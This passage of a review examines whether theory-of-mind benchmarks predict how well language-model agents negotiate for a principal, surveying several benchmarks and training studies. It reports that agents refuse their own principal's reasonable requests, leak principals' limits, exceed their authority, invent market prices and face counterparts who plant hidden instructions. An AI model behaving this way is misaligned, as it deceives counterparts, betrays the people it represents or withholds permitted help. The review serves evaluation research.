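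Retraining Llama with reinforcement learning is a stronger test, because it raised the model's accuracy on a first-person version of ToMi from 61 to 81 per cent. Accuracy on the conversational questions went from 71.4 to 70.8 per cent. The model's overall rating in emotional-support conversations fell slightly but significantly, and its rating for ethical conduct fell by 0.40 points. At least for this model, a 20-point gain on a theory-of-mind benchmark brought no general improvement in live conversation.

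None of these tasks was a negotiation. The user wanted the model's help and had no reason to mislead it, and the model didn't have to protect anything from the user. The tasks are therefore more like the café owner briefing her own agent than that agent bargaining with the dealer's agent.

#### A small model learns to negotiate

*From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* has the most direct evidence from negotiations. Microsoft researchers trained a small, four-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3. Part of their project, called SocialRL, tested whether explicit reasoning about the partner leads to better deals.

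At each turn, the model had to write down its guess at what the partner wanted, choose an action and predict how the partner would respond. GPT-5.2 wrote the training examples. The researchers compared a model trained only on the actions in such examples with one also trained on the reasoning about the partner. This comparison matters because copying a better negotiator's offers should improve a model's deals even without any understanding of the partner.

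The models played four games. In Deal or No Deal, they divided books, hats and balls. CaSiNo is the campsite negotiation that NegotiationToM is based on. In Craigslist, they negotiated only the price of one item. Job Interview has five issues, including salary and workplace. Scores run from 0 to 1 and measure how much the deal is worth to the model's own side.

| Game | Untrained | Prompt to reason about partner | Trained on actions | Trained on actions and partner reasoning | GPT-5.2 |
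|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 0.589 | 0.575 | 0.580 | 0.596 | 0.655 |
| CaSiNo | 0.454 | 0.391 | 0.492 | 0.512 | 0.475 |
| Craigslist | 0.295 | 0.225 | 0.445 | 0.552 | 0.511 |
| Job Interview | 0.476 | 0.221 | 0.482 | 0.522 | 0.626 |
| Average | 0.454 | 0.353 | 0.500 | 0.546 | 0.567 |

In every game, asking the untrained model to reason about its partner made its deals worse, but training on partner reasoning produced better deals than training on actions alone. The advantage was smaller when one model trained on all four games together, with average scores of 0.525 for partner reasoning and 0.495 for actions alone.

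More than half of the average advantage came from Craigslist, where it was 0.107. In Deal or No Deal and CaSiNo it was 0.016 and 0.020, which could be chance. Craigslist is also the game with no issues to trade off against each other, so the model's gain there can't have been in the ability to find a deal like fast delivery at the dealer's price.

The researchers didn't train a third model on reasoning unrelated to the partner. Such a model would show whether the advantage came from thinking about the partner or from having more of GPT-5.2's reasoning to learn from.

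#### Predicting actions and inferring preferences

The researchers also measured separately how well the model inferred its partner's private preferences and how well it predicted the partner's next action. The untrained model was right about preferences 62 per cent of the time and about actions 54 per cent of the time. Training on partner reasoning raised accuracy on preferences to between 63 and 71 per cent, depending on the game, and accuracy on actions by about 30 points. The trained versions that predicted actions better also got better deals, but accuracy on preferences had little relationship with results.

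This doesn't necessarily contradict the oven example, where the agent's main problem is to find out what the dealer wants. Preference accuracy hardly changed, and a skill that varies little tends to correlate weakly with results even if it matters. Suppose that a one-point gain in either skill improves deals by the same amount. If accuracy at predicting actions had a standard deviation of 10 points and correlated with results at 0.8, then preference accuracy with a standard deviation of 3 points would correlate at only about 0.37, given the same amount of noise. The researchers don't report the correlations, so readers can't tell whether this effect explains the whole difference between the skills.

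The correlation also comes from versions of one small model. A version that had learned more from GPT-5.2 would probably predict and bargain better, even if its predictions played no part in its choices. The model wrote its prediction after choosing its action, so the prediction could not change that choice, although learning to predict may have improved its choices indirectly.

Predicting actions may still matter more than inferring preferences. An agent may know that the dealer cares most about price but not whether he will refuse, counter or walk away if it asks for a quarter of the price issue. Cosentino and colleagues found that sellers gained little from being told the buyer's priorities, perhaps partly because they were poor at predicting how the buyer would react.

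#### Better deals without partner reasoning

In the main part of the project, the researchers used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only for the value of its deals. The resulting specialists averaged 0.584 on the same four games, higher than the 0.546 from training on partner reasoning. Their training included no examples of reasoning about the partner, except possibly in a preliminary round of imitation for Craigslist.

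Many of the changes in the model's behaviour were ordinary bargaining habits. When it played a Craigslist buyer, only 3 per cent of its opening offers were below its target price before training, compared with 78 per cent afterwards. Before training, it also revealed its target price in 53 per cent of its messages, and imitation alone cut this to 1 per cent. The model also learned to invent market prices to support its offers. An agent can get better deals in these ways without understanding the other party any better.

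Training on one game did not reliably improve results in another. Training on Craigslist raised the score in a second price-bargaining game from 0.174 to 0.491, but training the model to negotiate meeting times lowered its Job Interview score from 0.479 to 0.311. If practice at one kind of negotiation can make a model worse at another, a score on theory-of-mind stories is unlikely to predict performance in every kind.

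### Perspective-taking in people

There is better evidence that thinking about the other side helps people negotiate. In *Why It Pays to Get Inside the Head of Your Opponent* (2008), Galinsky, Maddux and colleagues studied MBA students in negotiation courses. They distinguished perspective-taking (considering what another person thinks and wants) from empathy (connecting with what the person feels).

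In two of their three studies, students negotiated the sale of a petrol station. The most the buyer could pay was less than the least the seller would take, so no price could satisfy both. But the seller would need a job after a long sailing trip, and the buyer needed managers, so they could agree on a lower price if the buyer also offered the seller a job.

In the first study, 24 of 35 pairs found a deal of this kind. Pairs who scored higher on a perspective-taking questionnaire were more likely to succeed, though the result was only just significant. When the roles were analyzed separately, only the buyer's score was linked to success, probably because the buyer had to draw out the seller's plans and see what they were worth. The researchers controlled for gender and five broad personality traits but not for intelligence, so general ability could explain this correlation too. The students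 filled in the questionnaire a week after negotiating, so their success or failure may have affected their answers.

The second study avoids both problems because the researchers randomly assigned instructions to the buyers. Pairs reached a deal 76 per cent of the time when the buyer was told to consider the seller's thoughts, interests and purposes, 54 per cent when told to consider the seller's feelings, and 39 per cent when told to concentrate on their own role. The difference between 76 and 39 per cent is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 76 and 54 per cent could be. Sellers were most satisfied with how they were treated by buyers who had been told to consider the seller's feelings.

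In the third study, negotiators discussed a job offer with eight issues, and the two sides valued four of them differently enough to trade. Galinsky and colleagues report that across the studies, perspective-taking helped negotiators create and claim value, while empathy helped less and sometimes did harm. Later research by some of the same psychologists found that which approach works better depends on the situation, according to The Glass Hammer's *When to Use Your Head and When to Use Your Heart*.

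A similar instruction helped the students but harmed the small Qwen model. The students presumably already knew how to work out another person's interests and how to use the answer, so they only needed a reminder. A developer can't assume that a model has both abilities. If it lacks one, the instruction may just give it another task to get wrong.

These experiments don't validate theory-of-mind tests, even for people. The questionnaire measures how often people say they try to see both sides of a question, not whether they see the other side correctly. A false-belief test such as the Sally–Anne task wouldn't have helped distinguish the buyers who found out that the seller needed a job from those who didn't, because practically every MBA student would pass it.

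## Interactive tests proposed as replacements

Several research groups now test how well a model understands another party by having the two negotiate or work on a joint task, then scoring the outcome. This is closer to the café owner's situation than a story about marbles, but a good score can still have several explanations. A model may get a low price because it understood the seller or because the seller gives way to everyone.

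To forecast how well an agent will negotiate for someone, and to show whether theory of mind is the reason, a test has to supply five things:

- *Hidden preferences with known values.* The agent can't see what the dealer wants, but the researchers know exactly. Otherwise they can't mark the agent's estimate or work out how good a deal was possible.
- *A counterpart that responds.* The agent's questions and offers affect what it learns and what the other side offers next.
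- *Separate scores for inference and action.* A single score for the deal can't distinguish an agent that misread the dealer from one that read him correctly and made a poor offer.
- *A full-information condition.* The agent repeats the negotiation with the dealer's preferences supplied. If it still does badly, the problem is in its planning, arithmetic or nerve.
- *A principal whose interests the agent can betray.* Someone has given the agent limits and secrets, so it can fail by revealing or overstepping them even if the price is good.

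### TERMS-Bench

In *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models haggle over a single price with a computer program. The program has a reservation value, a degree of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive), all hidden from the model. It determines its own offers, acceptances and refusals, and GPT-5.2 only puts them into words. Every model faces the same set of hidden values, so differences in results come from the models.

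Suppose the program is playing a seller who last asked for $p_{k-1}$ and will accept no less than $r$. Its next price is

$$p_k = p_{k-1} - \lambda\,(p_{k-1} - r)$$

plus some random noise. If the dealer's last price was 5,600 dollars, his limit is 4,200 and $\lambda$ is 0.25, he comes down by a quarter of the remaining 1,400 dollars, to 5,250. The fraction $\lambda$ is larger when the seller is in a hurry and smaller when the buyer has just made a big concession.

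Each of 13 models played 1,800 negotiations. In a third of them, no price suited both sides, and the models almost never made a deal. When a deal was possible, every model except GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, reached one at least 95 per cent of the time. The models differed much more in the share of the available range they won. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.69, which in the oven example would mean buying at about 4,445 dollars. ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro averaged 0.52 and GPT-4o-mini 0.19. A program that conceded 30 per cent of the remaining distance to its limit with each offer averaged 0.39.

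TERMS-Bench also asks the models to estimate the other side's reservation value, urgency and stance during each negotiation, and scores these estimates separately from the deal. Grok 4.20 made the most accurate estimates but came ninth on price, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made the least accurate and came fifth. Across all 13 models, the published averages give a correlation of about 0.3 between accuracy and the share of the range won, which could easily be chance with so few models and so little variation in accuracy. None of the leading models' estimates improved during the negotiation, and some got worse.

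#### Supplying the information

Zhang and colleagues then gave the models two kinds of help. In one condition, the model received the probabilities that an ideal reasoner would assign to the other side's hidden values, given everything said and offered so far. In the other, it received the actual values. They compared the models' results with those of a reference program that plays the best strategy for this game, and divided the gap between the unaided model and that program into three parts.

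| Model | Closed by ideal probabilities | Closed by going on to reveal the actual values | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The first column of figures shows how much each model would gain by drawing the best possible conclusions from the same conversation. This is the closest this literature comes to measuring the value of better inference, and the gain was small for all four models. When given the actual values, Opus 4.7 improved enough to outperform the reference program. GPT-4o-mini did badly whatever it knew, so its problem was choosing what to do.

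Inference may still be important despite these figures. A language model may find a list of probabilities hard to use, and an agent with better insight into people might ask questions that produce better evidence. The actual values produced large gains, whereas sellers in the car purchase did not reliably gain from knowing the buyer's priorities. But those sellers never learned the buyer's reservation value, which is the most useful thing to know when haggling over a price.

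TERMS-Bench also has versions of the program that set prices by the same rules but word their messages differently. Some use wording that reflects the program's real stance, and others use neutral wording. All 13 models got worse deals when the wording reflected the stance, by up to 0.06 of the range, or about 50 dollars on the oven. Zhang and colleagues think that friendly messages led the models to concede too much and that pressure disrupted their bargaining. A model could recognise the dealer's mood and still lose money by reacting to it.

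TERMS-Bench has only one issue to settle, so it can't test whether an agent would find a trade such as accepting the dealer's price in return for fast delivery. The agent also represents no one. Liu points out that the agent's words don't affect the program's prices, so an agent could reveal its limit without getting a worse price.

### Tests with a principal to betray

Liu's own benchmark, SovereignNegotiation-Bench, adds the principal and penalizes careless talk. It has 252 situations, each played against seven counterpart tactics, such as a very low opening offer, false urgency or a message containing a hidden instruction to the agent. The agent can ask its principal for approval, and a program answers as the principal. In 30 per cent of situations, the principal tightens the agent's limit partway through. Liu counts a negotiation as a "faithful success" only if the agent reaches the right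 outcome without breaking its limits, exceeding its authority or revealing a secret.

Seventeen freely downloadable models achieved this in 6 to 75 per cent of negotiations. Almost half of their agreements involved at least one breach. In one dispute over an internet bill, an agent asked for a credit of 165 dollars but added that its client would complain to the regulator unless she got at least 145, and it got exactly 145.

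The counterpart follows fixed rules, so Liu could measure how much an agent loses by revealing its limit. He replayed negotiations with one added line stating that limit. A careful rule-based agent's average share of the available value fell from 0.70 to zero. For two language models, the share fell by about 0.3 in negotiations that ended in a deal with or without the added line and where the agent hadn't already revealed its limit.

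That careful rule-based agent scored 92 per cent on faithful success, higher than any language model. It shares useful evidence, never reveals its limit, asks before exceeding its authority and appeals to a higher level when an institution stonewalls. Liu wrote it knowing how the scenarios were generated, which gave it an advantage. But it has no model of what the counterpart believes or wants, so a high score on this benchmark doesn't require theory of mind. Liu's scoring also doesn't assess the agent's view of the other side.

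#### PrincipalBench

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) focuses on how agents respond to pressure from the other side. In its benchmark, PrincipalBench, an agent receives a briefing from its principal and talks separately to a counterpart played by another language model. In one example, the owner of a used car is asking $15,000 but would accept $12,000, and the buyer asks for the lowest price she would take. The agent can fail by revealing that figure, giving in to an ultimatum or mentioning that the seller is eager to complete the sale. It can also fail by refusing its own principal's reasonable requests, such as summarising her notes, so a model can't score well by refusing everything.

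Nine of 13 models failed in fewer than 20 per cent of runs. GPT-5 failed in 71 per cent and Qwen3.5-27B in 75 per cent, mostly because they refused to do things they should have done. Li and Shi also wrote a prompt with seven rules of loyalty, one of which tells the agent to treat the counterpart as a stranger whose claims it can't verify. With this prompt, the agent mistook its own principal for the stranger and refused her in 9 of 12 cases designed to check for that mistake. Labelling each message with its speaker cut this to 3 of 12.

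When Liu tried this prompt on a small Qwen model, it committed fewer breaches, but the share of negotiations ending in a deal fell from 59 to 26 per cent. PrincipalBench alone would not reveal this drop, because it scores the agent's conduct and gives no credit for deals. The two benchmarks can also rank the same model very differently. Qwen3.5-27B came last among Li and Shi's 13 models but fifth among Liu's 17. One model is little evidence, but a buyer shouldn't assume that two tests of loyalty will give similar results.

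#### SocialReasoning-Bench

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench*, released in May 2026, scores both the deal and how the agent reached it. The agent buys a product for its user in one task and arranges a meeting in the other. Outcome optimality is the share of the available value that the agent won for its user. Due diligence is how often the agent did what a sensible rule-based advocate would have done at the same point, such as checking the calendar before replying or proposing the user's favourite time first. An agent that accepts the first offer and happens to get a good one scores well on outcome and badly on diligence.

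Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, each negotiating against Gemini 3 Flash. The agents nearly always completed the task, but when buying, all four gave away almost all the available value. GPT-4.1 was careless and got a poor result in 95 per cent of purchases. The other three were diligent in roughly 90 per cent of their purchases but still got poor results. Telling the agents to consult every source and push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's outcome score by 0.12 in purchases and 0.21 in scheduling, but barely changed GPT-4.1's.

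The scheduling task tests understanding of the other side less than it appears to. Microsoft made the other person's preferences the exact reverse of the user's, so an agent can work them out by reversing its user's ranking. An agent prone to the fixed-sum error would therefore get the right answer here, and could do well on this task but still miss the trade between price and delivery.

### Coordinating without talking

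Other researchers use joint tasks instead of bargaining, such as EnactToM's simulated house, described earlier. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) uses a much simpler task based on Schelling points, which are choices that people settle on without communicating because each expects the other to find them obvious.

Two copies of a model play a tailor and a surgeon. Both see the words "bicycle", "scalpel", "fabric" and "stitches", and they win if they pick the same one. The best choice depends on who knows what:

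- If both know the other's profession, they should choose "stitches", which suits both.
- If only the tailor knows the other's profession, both should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of sewing, and the tailor should realise this.
- If neither knows, they should choose "bicycle", which stands out without any knowledge of professions.

The facts are the same in all three versions, so a model can't succeed in all of them by learning one answer. Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two versions. Most of the others did so in only 20 to 30 per cent of games when one player didn't know the other's profession. Two players choosing at random would both pick the expected word about 6 per cent of the time. When neither player knew the other's profession, nearly every model failed unless prompted to think about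 what the other player knew, and even Gemini had trouble.

In many of the failed games, the models correctly described what each player knew but still chose different words. These failures show the same gap between literal and functional theory of mind, in a game that doesn't require players to calculate payoffs or carry out a plan over several turns.

The game differs greatly from a delegated negotiation, though, because both players want the same thing, neither can learn anything from the other, and there is no principal. Each model also played only with a copy of itself, and two copies may agree because they have the same associations. Rocca and colleagues say future work should test people and pairs of different models.

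### Questions drawn from real failures

For *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) started with records of AI agents that had failed while working together. They reviewed 242 cases that other researchers had labelled as misalignment between agents, looking for ones where an agent had overlooked something about another agent's role, knowledge or intentions. In one, an agent managing a Spotify account needed an access token, but a supervising agent sent a password. The test question is what the Spotify agent needed and what the supervisor should have sent.

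Only 39 of the 242 cases, or 16 per cent, could be turned into a clear question of this kind. In many of the others, the agents repeated themselves, echoed their prompts or followed conflicting settings. If that is typical, most breakdowns between agents aren't simply failures to understand another agent's mind, although some such failures may leave too little evidence to write a question about.

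The finished test replaces the invented stories of older benchmarks, but it is still a set of questions and adds no interaction. It marks an answer as correct if its wording overlaps enough with a reference answer, so a wrong claim that uses the right words can pass. Ishfaq and Melo also tried training a small model on the items, but the training barely changed the model, so the result doesn't show whether such practice helps.

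### How the tests compare

The table sets the six tests against the five requirements.

| Test | Hidden preferences with known values | Counterpart responds | Scores inference separately | Full-information condition | Principal to betray | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TERMS-Bench | Yes, on one issue | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Partner model, outcome, rule violations |
| SovereignNegotiation-Bench | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Outcome and conduct |
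| PrincipalBench | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Conduct |
| SocialReasoning-Bench | Yes, but predictable in scheduling | Yes | No | No | Yes | Outcome and conduct |
| Schelling-point test | No, hidden knowledge only | No | Partly, from written reasoning | Partly | No | Coordination and reasoning |
| ToMAS | No | No | Only inference | No | No | Answers about a partner |

TERMS-Bench is the only one of the six that scores an agent's model of its partner during a negotiation, but it is also the only one of the four negotiation tests without a principal. SovereignNegotiation-Bench, PrincipalBench and SocialReasoning-Bench could show that an agent served its principal badly, but not whether it had misunderstood the other side. Combining TERMS-Bench's hidden values and information conditions with Liu's principal would fill every column. The combined test would still need several issues to trade and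 a real person behind the other agent whom that agent could misunderstand.

### Objections to interactive tests

#### Scripted counterparts may not behave like real ones

Using a fixed program as the counterpart makes results comparable, but it may reward tactics that fail against other counterparts. TERMS-Bench's ranking of models hardly changed when Zhang and colleagues replaced their invented prices with prices from an Amazon catalogue (a rank correlation of 0.90 across 11 models). But the program followed the same rules both times, so this shows only that the ranking doesn't depend on the prices. Liu describes his own counterpart as harsher than today's language models, which often fail to exploit a limit they have been told.

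Using a language model as the counterpart causes other problems. One small model that Li and Shi trained failed in 33 of 108 runs against Claude Sonnet, 38 against GPT-5 and 49 against Gemini 3 Flash. A buyer who saw only one of these figures could misjudge the model. Language models are also poor stand-ins for people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same customer-service tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, so an agent that did well with them might do worse with people.

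This is a strong objection to using a scripted test to predict prices in a real market. It matters less when researchers use the test to find out why an agent fails, because a model that can't use the dealer's exact limit against a simple program is unlikely to use it well against a person.

#### Model judges make mistakes

In *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents settle everyday plans, such as how to split a repair bill. Each agent had private conditions, and a program checked whether the final plan met them. A model judge also rated how well each agent had achieved its goal. Thirty-six per cent of the conversations that the judge rated 8 out of 10 or higher failed the researchers' full check, either because the plan didn't work or because the conversation didn't support it. GPT-5.6 Luna got a slightly higher average rating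 than Gemini 3.7 Flash but passed the check in only 52 per cent of tasks, compared with 82.5 per cent for Gemini.

Judges can also disagree with each other. Li and Shi's judges agreed perfectly on 60 clear-cut cases. But on the outputs of one small trained model, many of which were borderline, they agreed barely more than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.08, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Fixed rules avoid this problem but miss some cases. Liu's software checks whether an agent has revealed its limit by searching for the figure next to words such as "lowest" or "accept", so it misses an agent that reveals the limit through a paraphrase or the pattern of its offers. Researchers can score the value of a deal without a judge, so the problem mostly affects tests of conduct.

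#### Outcomes mix many skills

An agent needs arithmetic, patience and obedience to instructions as well as insight, and a single score for the deal combines them all. A full-information condition is useful because it can help separate them. In TERMS-Bench, this condition showed that GPT-4o-mini couldn't use the facts even when it had them, while Opus 4.7's main problem was not having them. The other negotiation tests have no such condition, so a developer can't tell from a low score what to fix.

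#### Developers can train for these tests too

Interactive tests are harder to memorise than stories, but a model can learn how the counterpart works. In SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the counterpart closes a fixed fraction of the gap to its limit each time. Suppose the dealer's agent did the same and asked for $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$ in turn. His limit would then be

$$r = p_3 - \frac{(p_2-p_3)^2}{(p_1-p_2)-(p_2-p_3)}.$$

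With prices of $5,600, $5,250 and $4,987.50, the concessions are $350 and $262.50, and the formula gives exactly $4,200. An agent that learned this formula would appear to understand the dealer perfectly, but the formula would fail against a dealer who conceded in any other way. It is less exact in TERMS-Bench because the benchmark includes noise and its program reacts to the agent's own offers.

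There are already signs that training can raise scores in this way. Li and Shi's small models scored about 10 points lower on new items than on training items. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* trained a version of its small model on Microsoft's two tasks as well as the four games described earlier. That version averaged 0.627 across all six, compared with 0.613 for GPT-5.2. The test scenarios were new, so the model hadn't memorised the answers, but they were of the same kinds as the training scenarios, and such training doesn't reliably carry over to other kinds. A benchmark's owner can reduce the problem by keeping some counterparts secret and changing how they concede.

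### Keeping the questions as diagnostics

Question-based tests are still useful for diagnosing failures. TERMS-Bench requires 1,800 negotiations per model, each with several rounds, while a developer can run a few hundred questions after every change to a model. Questions also test one step in isolation. If an agent keeps revealing its principal's limit, FANToM's questions about who heard what can help show whether it has lost track of its conversations or doesn't treat the limit as a secret, two problems that need different fixes.

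Questions about a recorded negotiation, like those in *Mind or Message?*, are useful in the same way. Every model reads the same transcript, so their answers can't differ because one faced an easier opponent. A company could also write questions based on its own agents' failures, as Ishfaq and Melo did. These would probably be closer to its work than false-belief stories about marbles, though people should mark the answers.

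A wrong answer on a theory-of-mind question may point to a weakness in negotiation, but it doesn't establish one. One model in the rock, paper, scissors games predicted badly but played well, so developers should check whether a failure also appears in negotiations before spending money to fix it. The test should also include altered versions of the questions and cases where nobody is mistaken, because otherwise a higher score may only mean that the model has learned the format.

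### A study that would settle the matter

A convincing study would recruit several hundred real buyers and sellers of goods for which price, delivery date and warranty all matter, and measure what they want before they brief their agents. Their choices between possible deals would show how much money a week's delay is worth to them and when they would walk away. The researchers would carry out one randomly drawn deal per pair, so that everyone had a reason to choose carefully and brief their agents carefully.

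Every model would work from the same briefs and face the same mix of counterparts: programs, agents built on other companies' models, and people bargaining for themselves. For the programs, the researchers could borrow a design from Kang and colleagues, who wrote each scenario in two versions that differ in one private fact, with no plan that is correct in both. Two simulated dealers might be identical except that one gives priority to price and the other to delivery. An agent that made both the same offer would lose value with at least one.

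Before negotiating, each model would take several tests:

- false-belief questions, with altered versions and true-belief controls
- questions about what someone wants, judged from their actions
- questions about recorded negotiations
- a scripted haggling test such as TERMS-Bench
- tests of general ability, arithmetic and instruction following, to serve as controls

The main analysis would estimate

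$$v_{mpc} = \beta T_m + \gamma G_m + u_p + w_c + e_m + \varepsilon_{mpc},$$

where $v_{mpc}$ is the value of the deal that model $m$ gets for principal $p$ from counterpart $c$. $T_m$ is the model's theory-of-mind score and $G_m$ stands for the control tests. The terms $u_p$ and $w_c$ allow for principals who are easy to serve and counterparts who are hard to deal with, $e_m$ covers everything else that makes one model better than another, and $\varepsilon_{mpc}$ is chance. The question is whether $\beta$ is above zero, and by how much.

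Running more negotiations per model can't make up for having too few models. If the value of one model's deals has a standard deviation of 0.3, then 200 negotiations give its average with a standard error of about 0.02, and another thousand would add little. The precision of $\beta$ then depends on the number of models, and estimating the partial correlation discussed earlier would take dozens of them. Many available models are also closely related, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models would.

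The study should therefore include an experiment that compares each model with itself under three conditions. In a third of negotiations, chosen at random, the agent would receive the counterpart's measured priorities and limit. In another third it would receive equally long notes with nothing useful in them, and in the rest it would receive nothing. Suppose two models have the same general ability, but the one with the higher theory-of-mind score gets better deals. If it does so because it understands the other side better, giving both models the counterpart's priorities and limit should help the lower scorer more and narrow the gap. If the gap stays the same, the score was probably measuring something else.

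In half of the negotiations, chosen separately, the researchers would ask the agent to estimate what the other agent was trying to get and what that agent's client wanted. They would not ask in the other half because the questions might change how the agent bargains. The answers would help distinguish the agent's misreadings from errors in the other side's briefing.

In the final step, the researchers would fit the equation using two-thirds of the principals and most of the developers, then publish forecasts for the remaining people and models before running their negotiations. A theory-of-mind benchmark would have predictive validity beyond general ability if adding its score made those forecasts more accurate. If it improved them even after the haggling test was included, buyers would have a reason to keep using it alongside the interactive tests. The researchers would have to value the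 deals by the principals' earlier choices rather than by their satisfaction afterwards, which was a poor guide in Anthropic's office market.
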